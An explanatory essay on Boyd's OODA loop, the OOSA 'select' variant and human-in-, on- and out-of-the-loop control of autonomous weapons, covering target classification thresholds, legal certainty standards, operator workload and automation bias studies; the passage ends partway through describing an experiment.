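# OODA and OOSA decision loops in autonomous weapons: human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control

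## The OODA loop and the three positions of the human

The OODA loop is a model of how people and organisations make decisions in a conflict. The letters stand for observe, orient, decide and act, four steps that a fighter pilot or a headquarters staff repeats as the situation changes. John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel, developed the idea from the 1970s onwards, and armed forces, engineers and business schools have since adopted it. It also supplies much of the vocabulary for the debate over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In that debate, a human is "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop", depending on how much control the person has over an attack. A related label, OOSA, replaces "decide" with "select" to describe a machine that picks an option by preset or learned criteria.

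### From dogfights to a theory of conflict

Boyd flew F-86 fighters in Korea near the end of the war, taught air combat tactics for six years, and later contributed heavily to the design of the F-15 and F-16. In the popular account, the loop grew out of the Korean War. Marra and McNeil, in *Understanding "the Loop"*, a 2013 law article on drones, present it as Boyd's explanation of why American fighters beat Soviet MiGs there, which was that the pilot who made faster and more accurate decisions had the advantage. Boyd denied that the loop began this way. In the early 1980s, he wrote in the margin of a critique by the military historian Roger Spiller that it came out of anomalies in the flight tests of the YF-16 and YF-17, two rival prototype fighters. Brown and Osinga (2025), in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*, reproduce the note and complain that historians keep repeating the Korean story.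 One of the historians they have in mind, Robinson, in *OODA Loop or Coffee Break?*, puts the 1974 test dogfights first and Korea second, so he and they may disagree less than the complaint suggests.

In an August 1976 briefing, Boyd argued that a fighter aircraft should be able to lose energy as quickly as it gains it. *Fast transients?* (Slightly East of New, 2010), an essay on a blog devoted to Boyd's work, explains that until about the late 1960s designers had concentrated on gaining energy, which meant planes that flew higher and faster. A pilot who can also shed energy quickly can turn so sharply that an attacker overshoots. Boyd began to generalise this idea on the next slide. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), the posthumous edition of his later briefings, argues that to win, one should operate at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better still, get inside the adversary's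 cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action. The adversary then acts on a mental picture that no longer fits the situation. These slides include Korea as an example, alongside the German blitzkrieg of 1940 and an Israeli raid of 1976.

The phrase "OODA loop" became famous but rarely appears in Boyd's own work. Chet Richards, who turned Boyd's pencil draft into the finished diagram, reviewed the 319 slides that came before the last briefing. He reports in Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025) that the phrase stands by itself on only five of them, and that Boyd defined it on none. The diagram dates from June 1995, less than two years before Boyd's death. By then a much simpler picture was spreading, a plain circle with four stations, which Boyd never drew. In the mid-1990s the US Joint Chiefs of Staff promised "OODA-loop dominance" in a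 long-term policy document, meaning going round the circle faster than the enemy.

### The four steps

The plain circle is still the best place to begin. Take an invented case, a missile battery guarding an airfield.

The crew first observes. Its radar shows an aircraft forty kilometres away, flying low and fast toward the airfield. The aircraft does not answer an electronic request to identify itself. Next the crew orients, which means working out what the data mean. The schedule lists no friendly flights at this hour, and enemy aircraft came up the same valley last week. The aircraft is probably hostile, though a friendly one with a broken transponder would look much the same. Then the commander decides. The choices include firing, waiting for a better look, calling the aircraft by radio and asking a higher headquarters. Last, the crew acts on that choice, say by launching a missile. It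 then watches the radar to see what the missile did, and the cycle starts over.

Marra and McNeil use an everyday example to show how much work these steps involve. A man called Dave meets a boulder on a road and walks around it, going through all four steps almost without noticing. A machine called Hal, facing the same boulder, needs sensors that detect the rock and the ground on either side, and some way to classify what they detect. If its observations are incomplete or wrong, the error affects every later step. Engineers have found the cycle useful for this reason. Thomas Sheridan, a leading scholar of robotics, describes machine systems with a four-stage model that parallels Boyd's: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation.

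This correspondence makes the cycle useful for thinking about weapons. At each step, one can ask whether a person or a machine does the work, and the answer can differ between steps. But even the model's proponents in engineering concede that it grossly oversimplifies how people and robots process information, partly because the stages overlap in time. The missile crew, for example, keeps watching the radar while it thinks.

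### Boyd's full diagram

Boyd's own drawing has the four stages in the usual order, with arrows marked "feed forward" leading from each to the next. It is the other arrows that spoil the circle. (The 2018 edition of the briefings lost part of the picture to a printing error; a corrected page, Air University's *Errata*, restores it.)

Orientation has by far the most components of any stage. Boyd included genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, new information, and a process of analysis and synthesis that breaks old ideas apart and builds new ones from the pieces. According to Slightly East of New, he worried about which of these should influence which, and eventually connected each one to all the others. In the missile battery, two crews can therefore read the same blip differently if one lost friends to an air raid yesterday and the other once nearly shot down an airliner.

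An arrow runs from orientation back to observation because what people already believe affects where they look and what they notice. For example, a crew that expects an attack from the north will watch the north.

Another arrow runs directly from orientation to action, bypassing the decision stage. Boyd called both links "implicit guidance and control", and Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* describes them as running "straight to observation and action". Brown and Osinga explain them as habits of response that people build up over a lifetime of going round the loop, or that a team acquires by working together for years. A well-drilled crew that recognises an incoming rocket fires at it without laying out the options and picking one. Boyd thought this was a strength. His last briefing starts from the practices people need to make intuitive to cope with urgent and unpredictable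 events, and he used the loop to explain where such practices come from and how people revise them.

The remaining arrows carry results back to observation. In the diagram, Boyd wrote "hypothesis" under decision and "test" under action, in keeping with his reading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by guessing and checking. The commander's decision to fire contains at least two guesses, that the aircraft is hostile and that the missile will hit it. The radar soon shows whether the missile hit, but it may never show whether the aircraft was hostile, since friendly and enemy aircraft vanish from the screen in the same way. This feedback tests aim better than identification, so a crew or machine that learns only from it could go on misidentifying targets for a long time.

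A person who makes the decision in this cycle depends on the orientation that came before it. If software has already marked the aircraft as hostile, the commander chooses among responses to a hostile aircraft and may never see the evidence that its transponder is broken. Including a decision step in a diagram also does not guarantee that anyone deliberates there, because trained people often skip it.

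In its 2009 *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan*, the US Air Force expected technology to cut the time for the whole loop to microseconds or nanoseconds by 2047 and to move the loop towards a "perceive and act" vector. This resembles Boyd's direct arrow from orientation to action, but Boyd had in mind habits that people form over years and keep correcting. At such speeds, no person could correct anything until the action was over.

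### The targeting cycle

Armed forces call the missile crew's work the targeting cycle and often divide it into six phases: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The phases correspond roughly to Boyd's steps as follows.

| OODA step | Phase of the targeting cycle | In the missile battery |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Find, fix, track | The radar detects the aircraft, pins down its position and follows it |
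| Orient | Spread over fix, track and the start of target | The crew works out whose aircraft it is and what it is likely to do |
| Decide | Target | The commander chooses a response and a weapon, and gives or withholds approval |
| Act | Engage | The battery fires |
| Observe again | Assess | The crew checks whether the aircraft is down and whether to fire again |

The OODA loop matches the military sequence least well at orientation, which Boyd considered the most important step but which has no phase of its own in that sequence. Identification is part of orientation, and a crew identifies an aircraft partly while fixing and tracking it and partly while preparing to attack. An engineer who automates finding, fixing and tracking can therefore also automate much of orientation, even if an officer still makes every decision to fire.

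### In, on and out of the loop

The loop phrases were in use before the campaign against "killer robots" began. In its 2009 plan, the US Air Force predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop" instead of "in the loop", and would monitor the execution of certain decisions. The three-part scheme that became standard in the weapons debate appeared in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The report described the scheme as a common way to divide robotic weapons. Two days later, the US Department of Defense issued its first public policy on autonomy in weapons, which used its own labels. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched these labels to the three loop terms, though not quite one for one.

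With a human in the loop, the weapon does not attack a target until a person approves that attack. The person performs the decide step. Machines may do all of the observing, much of the orienting and all of the missile's steering after launch, but if a battery's commander does not respond, the battery does not fire. Human Rights Watch classified the armed drones of 2013 as human-in-the-loop weapons.

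With a human on the loop, the weapon runs all four steps itself and attacks unless a supervisor stops it. To stop an attack, the supervisor has to complete a second, smaller cycle: notice what the machine is about to do, judge whether it is making a mistake, decide to step in, and get the command through before the missile launches or while someone can still call it off. The nearest existing examples Human Rights Watch gave were defences against incoming munitions, such as the American Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome.

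A human is out of the loop when, after activation, the weapon attacks and no one can intervene or no one is expected to. People act only before the cycle begins, when they write or train the criteria the weapon uses to pick targets and when they switch it on.

Requiring a person's approval and allowing a person to veto both give that person the power to prevent an attack, but they have different results when the person doesn't respond. If the radio link to the weapon fails, a weapon that needs approval can't attack, while one that needs only the absence of a veto will go ahead unless its designers have programmed it to hold fire whenever it loses contact.

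The line between "on" and "out of" the loop is less clear than the definitions suggest. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon with a human on the loop as "fully autonomous" if supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop. Its report cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured lethal autonomous robots but also worried that human oversight would achieve little if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". Although he and the campaigners disagreed about whether to build such weapons, both recognised that a person's formal position in the loop does not determine how much control that person has.

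### Which loop?

Marra and McNeil argue that the debate about humans and "the loop" uses language too imprecise to capture the differences that matter. They propose defining the loop as Boyd's OODA loop. This helps, but it leaves open how much of a military operation the loop covers. In their account of the drones of 2013, people usually decide when to launch a drone, what route it takes, and whether to move against a suspect. A military could automate only the first two decisions, or only the last, and in either case say that humans remained in the loop.

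Military activity on any timescale involves something like an OODA cycle. An engagement with a single target may take seconds or minutes, a mission such as one flight or patrol takes hours, and a campaign can last for months. Major J. P. Storr, whose objection Brown and Osinga report, argued that there are no OODA loops, because real command processes look markedly different and many of them run at once at various levels of the organisation. This seems overstated as a refutation of Boyd, since many cycles running at once are still cycles, but it is a good reason not to speak of "the loop" as if there were only one.

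Suppose a general orders a month of attacks on enemy radars, and a planner sends an armed drone to search one valley this afternoon. The drone finds a radar van and destroys it while nobody is watching. People made the decisions in the campaign and the mission, but the human was out of the loop in the engagement, because no one approved the strike on that van or could have stopped it. Suppose instead that the drone takes off, chooses its own route and searches the valley unaided, but asks an operator before it fires. The machine has then taken over most of the mission, but the human is in the loop for the engagement.

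The category can also change while the weapon is in the air, in which case "in-the-loop" and "on-the-loop" describe settings of the weapon. Under the 2009 plan, US Air Force commanders would set the level of autonomy by type of mission, and in some cases by phase of a mission, much as they set rules of engagement for their personnel. The humans monitoring the operation could change the level instantly. An aircraft might need human approval for each attack on the way to its target area, then defend itself against incoming missiles unless a human vetoed it.

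From here on, "the loop" means a single engagement, from detecting a target to assessing the attack's effect on it, unless the text names a mission or a campaign. We use this scope because the usual definition of an autonomous weapon is based on selecting and engaging targets, and both happen within the engagement. People's earlier decisions about where and when to send a weapon and what it may attack therefore fall outside the loop and need separate treatment.

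Even the boundaries of a single engagement can be unclear. An officer who sees twelve incoming rockets on a screen and releases interceptors against all of them has approved twelve attacks with one press of a button. If the officer instead tells the battery to shoot down whatever arrives in the next ten minutes, the battery runs its own loops and no human approves the individual attacks. The human is on the loop if someone keeps watching and can still stop the battery, and out of the loop otherwise.

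## What changes when "decide" becomes "select"

The term OOSA is rare and has no established source. It replaces "decide" with "select", reflecting doubt about whether a machine that picks an option by preset or learned criteria is deciding anything.

People who redraw Boyd's loop for machines have treated the "decide" step in different ways. In 2004, Rousseau and Breton modified the loop to help programmers build software agents and renamed the step "action-selection", which comes close to OOSA. Blaha's *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence* (2018) describes their version and then adds another, a machine loop that keeps the word "decide" but defines the step as selecting among possible responses. White, in *Untying the OODA Loop* (2026), thinks the step is disappearing. In White's "predict-act" model, the machine makes a prediction, assigns it a confidence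 score, and acts as soon as the score crosses a preset threshold.

The same machine could fit all three descriptions. "Select" also doesn't obviously mean less than "decide", since the US National Research Council's *Complex Operational Decision Making in Networked Systems of Humans and Machines* (2014) paraphrases the "decide" step taught to fighter pilots as "choose an action". Whether the change of verb matters depends on what happens during that step.

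### The machine's cycle

Blaha's machine loop has the same four stages and arrows as Boyd's, but orientation has different contents. Chip architecture replaces genetic heritage, an operating system replaces cultural traditions, and "machine intelligence", meaning databases and whatever the algorithms have learned, replaces previous experience. The first two are loose analogies. The third matters more because it means that a machine's past consists of stored profiles and numbers set in training. The machine in the paper mostly acts on data streams and displays. Weapons were not Blaha's main concern, and Blaha expected that people would rarely let machines take actions known to harm humans, least of all in war.

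In a hypothetical example of the cycle in a weapon, a brigade has sent a loitering munition to look for mobile missile launchers in a valley. The munition is a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it.

Its camera and infrared sensor produce a stream of images, each represented as a grid of numbers. Detection software marks the patches that stand out from the background, and tracking software links them from one frame to the next, so that a vehicle passing under a bridge is still treated as the same object. The later steps use only what the detector finds, so if it is built to detect only vehicles, those steps don't account for people standing beside them.

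Next, a classifier scores each object against the categories it was trained on. One vehicle might get 0.83 for launcher, 0.12 for lorry and 0.05 for bus. The raw launcher score measures how strongly the image resembles the launchers in the training data, so 0.83 does not necessarily mean an 83% chance that the vehicle is a launcher. Engineers can calibrate the scores by adjusting them until about 80% of the objects that score 0.8 for launcher are launchers. The calibration holds for conditions like those of the test, but may not hold in snow or smoke, or when an enemy uses decoys.

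The program now checks the category against a list of approved targets and the score against a threshold. If launchers are on the list and the threshold is 0.8, the vehicle passes; with a threshold of 0.9 it would not. American autonomous weapons have used this kind of matching, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), which former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work wrote for CNAS, a Washington think tank. If an object has no match in the library of approved targets, the weapon does not attack it, but this does not protect a bus that the program scores as a launcher.

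When several objects pass the comparisons, a rule ranks them, perhaps by type, distance or score, and assigns them to different munitions if there is more than one. The program then issues the fire command, which makes this weapon dive. The "select" in OOSA therefore covers the comparisons and the ranking, and in a simple case it only checks whether one number is larger than another.

Real weapons run longer or shorter versions of this cycle. Sari's legal study *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes two Israeli weapons. The Harpy flies to a set area and searches for radar emissions. It compares each emission with a library of hostile signatures, dives on a match, and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, uses a camera and recognises targets by features learned from examples of the target type. In standard use, an operator assigns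 each bomb a particular target, so Sari considers a hypothetical, more autonomous use in which such a weapon searches an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds, and tracks its chosen target until impact.

These cases differ in how directly the machine can sense what makes an object a target. An enemy air-defence radar is a target because of what it is, and its emissions reveal it. A camera records only shapes and heat, so the classifier uses features that are proxies for the military facts. Sari points out that the classifier's reliability depends on how good those proxies are.

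### What people fix before the cycle runs

At every step the machine works inside choices that somebody made earlier.

| Step | What the machine does | What people have already chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Records images, radar returns or radio emissions | The sensors, the search area and the length of the search |
| Detection and tracking | Separates objects from the background and follows them | The kinds of object it looks for at all |
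| Classification | Scores each object against each category | The categories, and the training examples and their labels |
| Comparison | Checks the category against the list and the score against the threshold | The target list and the threshold |
| Ranking | Puts the matching objects in order | The rule of priority |
| Fire command | Attacks, or waits | Whether the command needs a person's approval |

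These choices can be large. In the 1990s and after, the US military developed and successfully tested a munition called LOCAAS, which could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy whatever matched its target library. It never entered service. According to CNAS, defence officials thought the risk of attacking the wrong thing was too high and grew with the area and duration of the search.

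Armed forces have long had many people narrow the pool of possible targets in stages, and Sari bases an account of autonomous weapons on this practice. In a planned NATO operation, the alliance's governing council approves the types of target that its forces may consider. Staff officers collect and study candidates, and reviewers check the intelligence behind each one and then whether it is a lawful target. A commander approves a ranked list, and just before firing, the crew confirms that the object in front of it is the one on the list. An autonomous weapon takes over some of the last stages, so Sari holds that even such a weapon does not fully automate target selection. Sari considers a deployed weapon that runs the whole sequence unrealistic for now, because it would need something close to the computing power and data of an intelligence headquarters and would have to judge how far to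 trust its sources.

The stages also help classify borderline weapons such as landmines. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, observe that even landmines count as autonomous weapons under the usual definition. Sari disagrees because a mine typically reacts to whatever steps on it, without applying criteria or comparing anything. Sari's view seems better for understanding OOSA, because a loop that includes "select" should contain at least a test that some objects fail. Some mines do select targets, if crudely. The American CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo after detecting the sound of a hostile submarine.

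Weapons at the other edge choose only within a group that a person has picked. The American CBU-105 dispenser glides over a column of armoured vehicles and releases 40 small warheads, each of which finds its own vehicle. CNAS reports that the US Department of Defense calls this weapon semi-autonomous because a person chose the column, though the warheads select the individual vehicles within seconds.

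The people who make these choices may never meet. For example, an engineer labelled the training images years ago, a staff officer wrote the target list last month, and the commander set the threshold this morning. Bill Ault, a reader who replied to White's article, called a confidence score "calcified history" for this reason. When a commander raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, the meaning of those numbers depends on the labels and on assumptions about the enemy, most of which the commander has never seen.

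### Setting the threshold

The following example uses invented figures to work through the choice of threshold, but the arithmetic applies to any system of this type.

Suppose the valley contains 1,000 objects that the munitions can detect, and 50 of them are lawful targets. At a loose threshold, the system flags 90% of the lawful targets and 2% of the other 950 objects, which gives 45 correct flags and 19 wrong ones. At a stricter threshold, it flags 70% of the lawful targets and 0.5% of the rest, which gives 35 correct flags and about 5 wrong ones.

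| Threshold | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Lawful targets missed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 45 | 19 | 5 | 70% |
| Strict | 35 | about 5 | 15 | 88% |

Even with an error rate of 2%, almost a third of the flags are wrong because the other objects outnumber the lawful targets nineteen to one.

Neither threshold is the technically correct one. Moving from strict to loose gains 10 lawful targets and adds about 14 wrong attacks, if the system attacks everything it flags. Write *V* for the value of destroying a lawful target and *C* for the harm of attacking anything else. The loose threshold is better only if

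45*V* − 19*C* > 35*V* − 4.75*C*,

which simplifies to *V* > 1.4*C*, roughly. Whoever picks the loose threshold has accepted, knowingly or not, that destroying one more launcher is worth more than sparing 1.4 other objects. Engineers can measure how many errors of each kind a threshold produces. They can't measure *C*, and a single *C* is in any case a fiction, since it gives an abandoned lorry the same weight as a full bus.

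The strict threshold can also lead to deaths, because it leaves 15 launchers in the valley instead of 5, and they may be about to fire on a town. White has a similar trade-off in mind when advising commanders to demand near-certainty in a crisis where the facts are unclear and one mistaken shot could start a war, and to lower the threshold in fast defensive fighting. Setting the threshold is a value judgement that somebody has to make before the cycle runs, since the program only applies it.

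A threshold that suits one place can be wrong for another. If the same munitions go to a second valley with 1,000 objects, of which only 5 are lawful targets, the loose threshold yields 4 or 5 correct flags and about 20 wrong ones, so only 18% are correct. Even the strict threshold yields 3 or 4 correct flags and 5 wrong ones. The machine treats each object exactly as it did before, but the mix of objects has changed, and that mix may be what the commander knows least about.

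The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, but it sets no single level of certainty, and states differ on how sure attackers must be. Sari lists several standards: Norway asks whether the object is more likely than not a lawful target, France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and the United Kingdom gives the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. On average, a flag in the first valley would meet the Norwegian test at either threshold, and a flag in the second would fail it at both. The tests apply to the particular object under attack, so an average is only a rough guide. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed level, because the right one depends on the military advantage at stake and the consequences of a mistake, which is the same trade-off as between *V* and *C*.

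### Does the machine decide anything?

People who say that machines only select are pointing to what these comparisons leave out. The program finds that 0.83 is greater than 0.8, but it doesn't represent why launchers are targets. If the launcher's crew climbs out with raised hands, a human attacker has a reason to stop, but the munition will stop only if an engineer foresaw the situation, trained a category for it and wrote a rule. White makes the related complaint that predict-act systems forecast what will happen without necessarily understanding why.

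Proportionality is harder still to judge, because the law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A classifier's score contains no information about who lives near the target or how much one launcher matters that day. Sari reports near universal agreement that current AI systems can't make such contextual judgements.

Another concern is that saying the machine "decided" gives an excuse to an officer who chose a reckless threshold. Work's paper for CNAS never mentions OOSA, but it makes the same distinction between the verbs. Weapons select and engage targets, while the decision to start a sequence of actions that may kill is left to "human intent and judgment" alone. On this view, the law does not allow a weapon to make legal determinations, and only people are accountable for what happens.

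The opposite case rests on the meaning of "select". Sari argues that selecting presupposes alternatives, criteria and a decision to prefer some candidates to others, so selection can hardly be what remains when the decision is removed. In its narrow sense, he argues, selection *is* the decisional part of targeting, as distinct from identifying things. The International Criminal Court has similarly defined directing an attack as "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack". In 2018 the United Kingdom took a different position, treating selection as something the machine did not do. It accepted that the Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles, detects targets by parameters that people specify, but denied that it could detect and select a target by its own reasoning.

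A better argument than any about vocabulary is that choosing a category of target does not establish that a particular object belongs to it. The people who sent the munition chose missile launchers and may have been right that launchers are lawful targets, but the vehicle by the bridge may not be a launcher. No one has seen that vehicle when the munition takes off, and only the machine has classified it by the time the munition dives. All 19 wrong flags in the first valley come from this classification step rather than from the target list. Sari's legal analysis reaches the same conclusion. The operator can settle in advance which kinds of object are lawful targets, but no one can confirm that a particular object is one of them until the weapon has found it.

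Learned criteria add to the difficulty. If an engineer writes a rule that a certain radar frequency and pulse pattern mean a hostile radar, another engineer can read it and object. When a network learns to recognize launchers from thousands of pictures, nobody writes the criterion. People chose the pictures and can measure the errors, but the network may be responding to the tracks that launchers leave in mud, or to the angle from which most of the pictures were taken. Such a machine selects by preset criteria only in the sense that its parameters were fixed before launch.

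Some machines could keep learning in the field. Sari notes that a system that adjusts its own target profiles or thresholds blurs the distinction between applying a legal category and changing it. This possibility is the most troubling, though perhaps not the most pressing. Lundgren and Wood say that such a system almost certainly couldn't go through the testing required before a military may field a weapon, and they warn against making such learning part of the definition of autonomy. The argument that machines do more than select should rest on weapons that have stopped learning, which still raise a milder form of the problem.

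Much of the disagreement comes from using "decide" in two senses. It can mean determining what happens, such as which vehicle is destroyed, or it can mean weighing reasons and answering for the result. The munition decides only in the first sense. A well-drilled human crew may act in much the same way, following Boyd's direct arrow from orientation to action. But the crew can stop when something looks odd, and an inquiry can later ask them why they didn't. "Select" is a fair word for what the machine does, provided nobody takes it to mean that people have already picked the object under attack.

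Sari and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, disagree about the legal consequences of this distinction. The ICRC holds that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody intervenes after activation, they must make that judgement when they activate the weapon, for every strike it might carry out. Sari replies that they have no particular object to assess at that moment, so the principle, taken strictly, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC does not believe. Sari would drop the principle and ask whether the machine can do its part of the checking well enough.

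The limits the ICRC wants on the targets, area and duration of such attacks are a partial answer. If the search covered a corner of the valley with 50 lawful targets and only 50 other objects, the system at the strict threshold would wrongly flag an object about once in every four searches. A commander could then come fairly close to knowing in advance that whatever the weapon selects will be a lawful target. But this would still be a forecast about the area, and Sari is right that no person has checked the vehicle.

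### Selection and the position of the human

Whether the machine decides or merely selects is a separate question from whether a human is in or on the loop, although writers often treat them as one. They use "select" whether the human is in, on or out of the loop. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) defines a human in the loop by machines that select targets and deliver force only on a human command, and a human out of the loop by machines that do both without human input. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites a definition of on-the-loop weapons as robots that "can select targets" while an operator can override them. The American Security Project, a US research organisation, uses both verbs for machines with a human on the loop, saying that they "analyze, decide, and act" and then giving as its example the Phalanx, which "selects targets".

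The Phalanx also shows the reverse, that the same way of selecting targets can go with different labels for the human's role. The American Security Project and Human Rights Watch classify the gun as human-on-the-loop. *Warfare* (2026) classifies it as human-out-of-the-loop, because such systems may permit human oversight but often have to act where oversight is impractical. The sources disagree about the human's role, not about how the gun identifies a missile.

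A more sophisticated weapon does not necessarily operate with less supervision. The Harpy checks for a radio signature and attacks without human approval. A future system that could weigh civilian harm against military advantage could much more reasonably be described as deciding, but it might still need an officer's approval before every shot.

In the first valley, at the loose threshold, the munitions flag the same 64 objects whatever the operators do. If each attack needs approval, the system sends 64 requests and attacks nothing until someone approves. If a supervisor can only veto, it attacks all 64 except those the supervisor stops in time. If there is neither approval nor veto, it attacks all 64, including the 19 it wrongly flagged. How many of those 19 a person would catch depends on what they can see and how long they have to look.

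## Human in the loop: approval before each attack

With a human in the loop, someone has to answer all 64 requests from the first valley, 19 of them mistaken. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, define the arrangement as requiring both human approval and events slow enough for the person to know the state of the system and evaluate the action it recommends. They think it best suits decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. Much of the argument about approval concerns systems that wait for permission but leave the person little time to evaluate the recommended action.

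### One engagement, from proposal to release

The vehicle by the bridge scored 0.83 for "launcher", above the 0.8 threshold, so a request for approval appears on an operator's screen in a distant command post. The screen shows a still image with a box round the vehicle, the label "launcher", the score, the vehicle's position on a map and the munition that would carry out the attack.

By this point, the system has filtered out much of what is in the valley. The operator does not see the objects that the detector ignored, such as people on foot, or the vehicles that scored 0.79. The operator also does not see that this vehicle scored 0.12 for lorry, unless the designers chose to display it.

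The operator can ask for live video and look for civilians around the vehicle. That video comes from the same camera that supplied the classifier, so an independent check needs another source, such as a second drone at a different angle, a patrol's report or a map of schools and hospitals. The operator also has to judge what the score does not cover, such as whether destroying this launcher justifies the risk to a farmhouse next to it. The operator cannot tell from the command post whether the classifier's training images resembled this valley.

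If the operator approves, the munition dives. The operator's decision is based on what they saw before the dive, and a bus may pull up near the target during it. Between approval and impact, the attack continues if the operator does nothing, and the operator can at most call it off.

| Step | What the operator sees | What has dropped out | What the operator can check independently | If no answer comes |
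|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request arrives | Image, label, score, position | Objects that the detector ignored or that scored too low | Nothing yet | No attack |
| The operator picks a request to examine | A ranked list | The reasons for the ranking, unless the designers display them | The order, by opening lower entries | No attack |
| The operator examines the target | Live video | Whatever lies outside the frame or under cover | Other sensors, reports, maps of protected sites | No attack, and the target may leave |
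| The operator approves or refuses | A prompt | Doubts that earlier staff never wrote down | A legal adviser's or senior officer's opinion | No attack |
| The weapon dives | Video of the approach | Whatever the camera can't show at that speed | Whether the scene has changed | The attack goes ahead |

The main safety advantage of this arrangement is that the weapon does not attack unless a human approves. The disadvantage is that real launchers may fire on a town while requests to attack them wait in the queue.

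This software does not have to be in the weapon. A decision support system proposes or ranks targets for people but does not release weapons. The best-known American example, the Maven Smart System, grew out of a 2017 project to find objects in drone footage. Its main contractor is the software company Palantir. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), Maven combines satellite images, other sensor data and intelligence on enemy troops. In a demonstration, a Pentagon official showed how it turns a detected threat into a targeting task, compares the available weapons and presents a commander with options. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* adds that a language model inside it, Anthropic's Claude, ranked targets by strategic importance. A commander who picks from Maven's options is in the loop by any definition, even though software has done much of the observing and orienting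 behind them.

### What an approval is worth

A careful operator can improve results more than a stricter threshold does. Suppose, with invented rates, that an operator has a second source of information and refuses 80% of the mistaken requests and 10% of the correct ones. The operator then approves about 41 attacks on lawful targets and 4 on anything else, compared with 35 and 5 under the strict threshold in the same valley. An operator who has only the munition's own picture, and refuses just one mistaken request in ten, is also "in the loop", but approves 45 attacks on lawful targets and 17 mistaken ones, almost as many mistaken attacks as with no human at all.

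A person who must approve each attack may not catch the classifier's mistakes. A lorry that the classifier mistakes for a launcher may well look like one to a person using the same camera, and a decoy may fool both. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) uses Boyd's loop to explain how an adversary who corrupts observation or orientation can cause a catastrophic decision without interfering with the decision step. The paper also warns that people tend to defer to authority, human or machine, and that regular use builds users' trust in a system until they turn their attention elsewhere.

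The form of the request also affects the decision. An officer who starts by asking what is happening in the valley might decide to wait or send a patrol, while one who is shown a box, a label and an "approve" button is answering a narrower question about one vehicle. When officers have time to examine only a third of the requests, the ranking determines which ones go unexamined.

### Targets per hour and minutes per check

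Let *r* be the number of requests per hour, *m* the minutes that a proper check takes, and *n* the number of operators. The operators can keep up only if

*r* × *m* ≤ 60 × *n*.

If the 64 requests arrive over two hours and each check takes five minutes, the checks require 160 minutes of work per hour. That takes three operators, with little slack when several requests arrive together. A lone operator completes 12 checks an hour while the backlog grows by 20. Because the weapon does not attack without approval, the backlog leads to missed launchers rather than mistaken strikes. But a commander who wants those launchers destroyed will press for shorter checks, and a lone operator would have to spend less than two minutes on each to keep up.

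The published figures for Maven imply checks of about this length. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* describes a goal of a thousand decisions an hour, each classing an object as friend or foe. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. If twenty people shared a thousand decisions an hour equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds.

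O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, counts more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli campaign against Iran in February 2026, and 13,000 after a month. Newsmax cites an estimate of 300 to 500 a day once the pace of American strikes had steadied. In Gaza, the Israeli military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, uses that figure to argue that a human signature on each strike reveals very little. It averages roughly 430 targets a day, which would take 215 hours to check at half an hour each, or 27 people on eight-hour shifts. At four hours each, the checks would need 215 people.

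These totals are too low because officers must also examine the proposals they refuse. Experienced analysts are also scarce. On the other hand, some of the Iranian targets had presumably been on file for years, which reduces the work. Even so, a large military could staff serious checks at this pace. O'Connor reports former officials saying that the people behind the systems may be unable to keep up. Whether they can depends partly on staffing decisions. A military that goes from 2,000 people to 20 has chosen to use the software to save labour, when it could have kept more people to examine each target for longer.

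### Experiments on automation bias

Having time to decide does little good if the approver doesn't use it to check. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged whether the aircraft in ten pictures were friendly or enemy by the shape of the wings and tail. They had ten seconds per picture, or seven in the harder rounds, which also hid more of the aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice that the instructions attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

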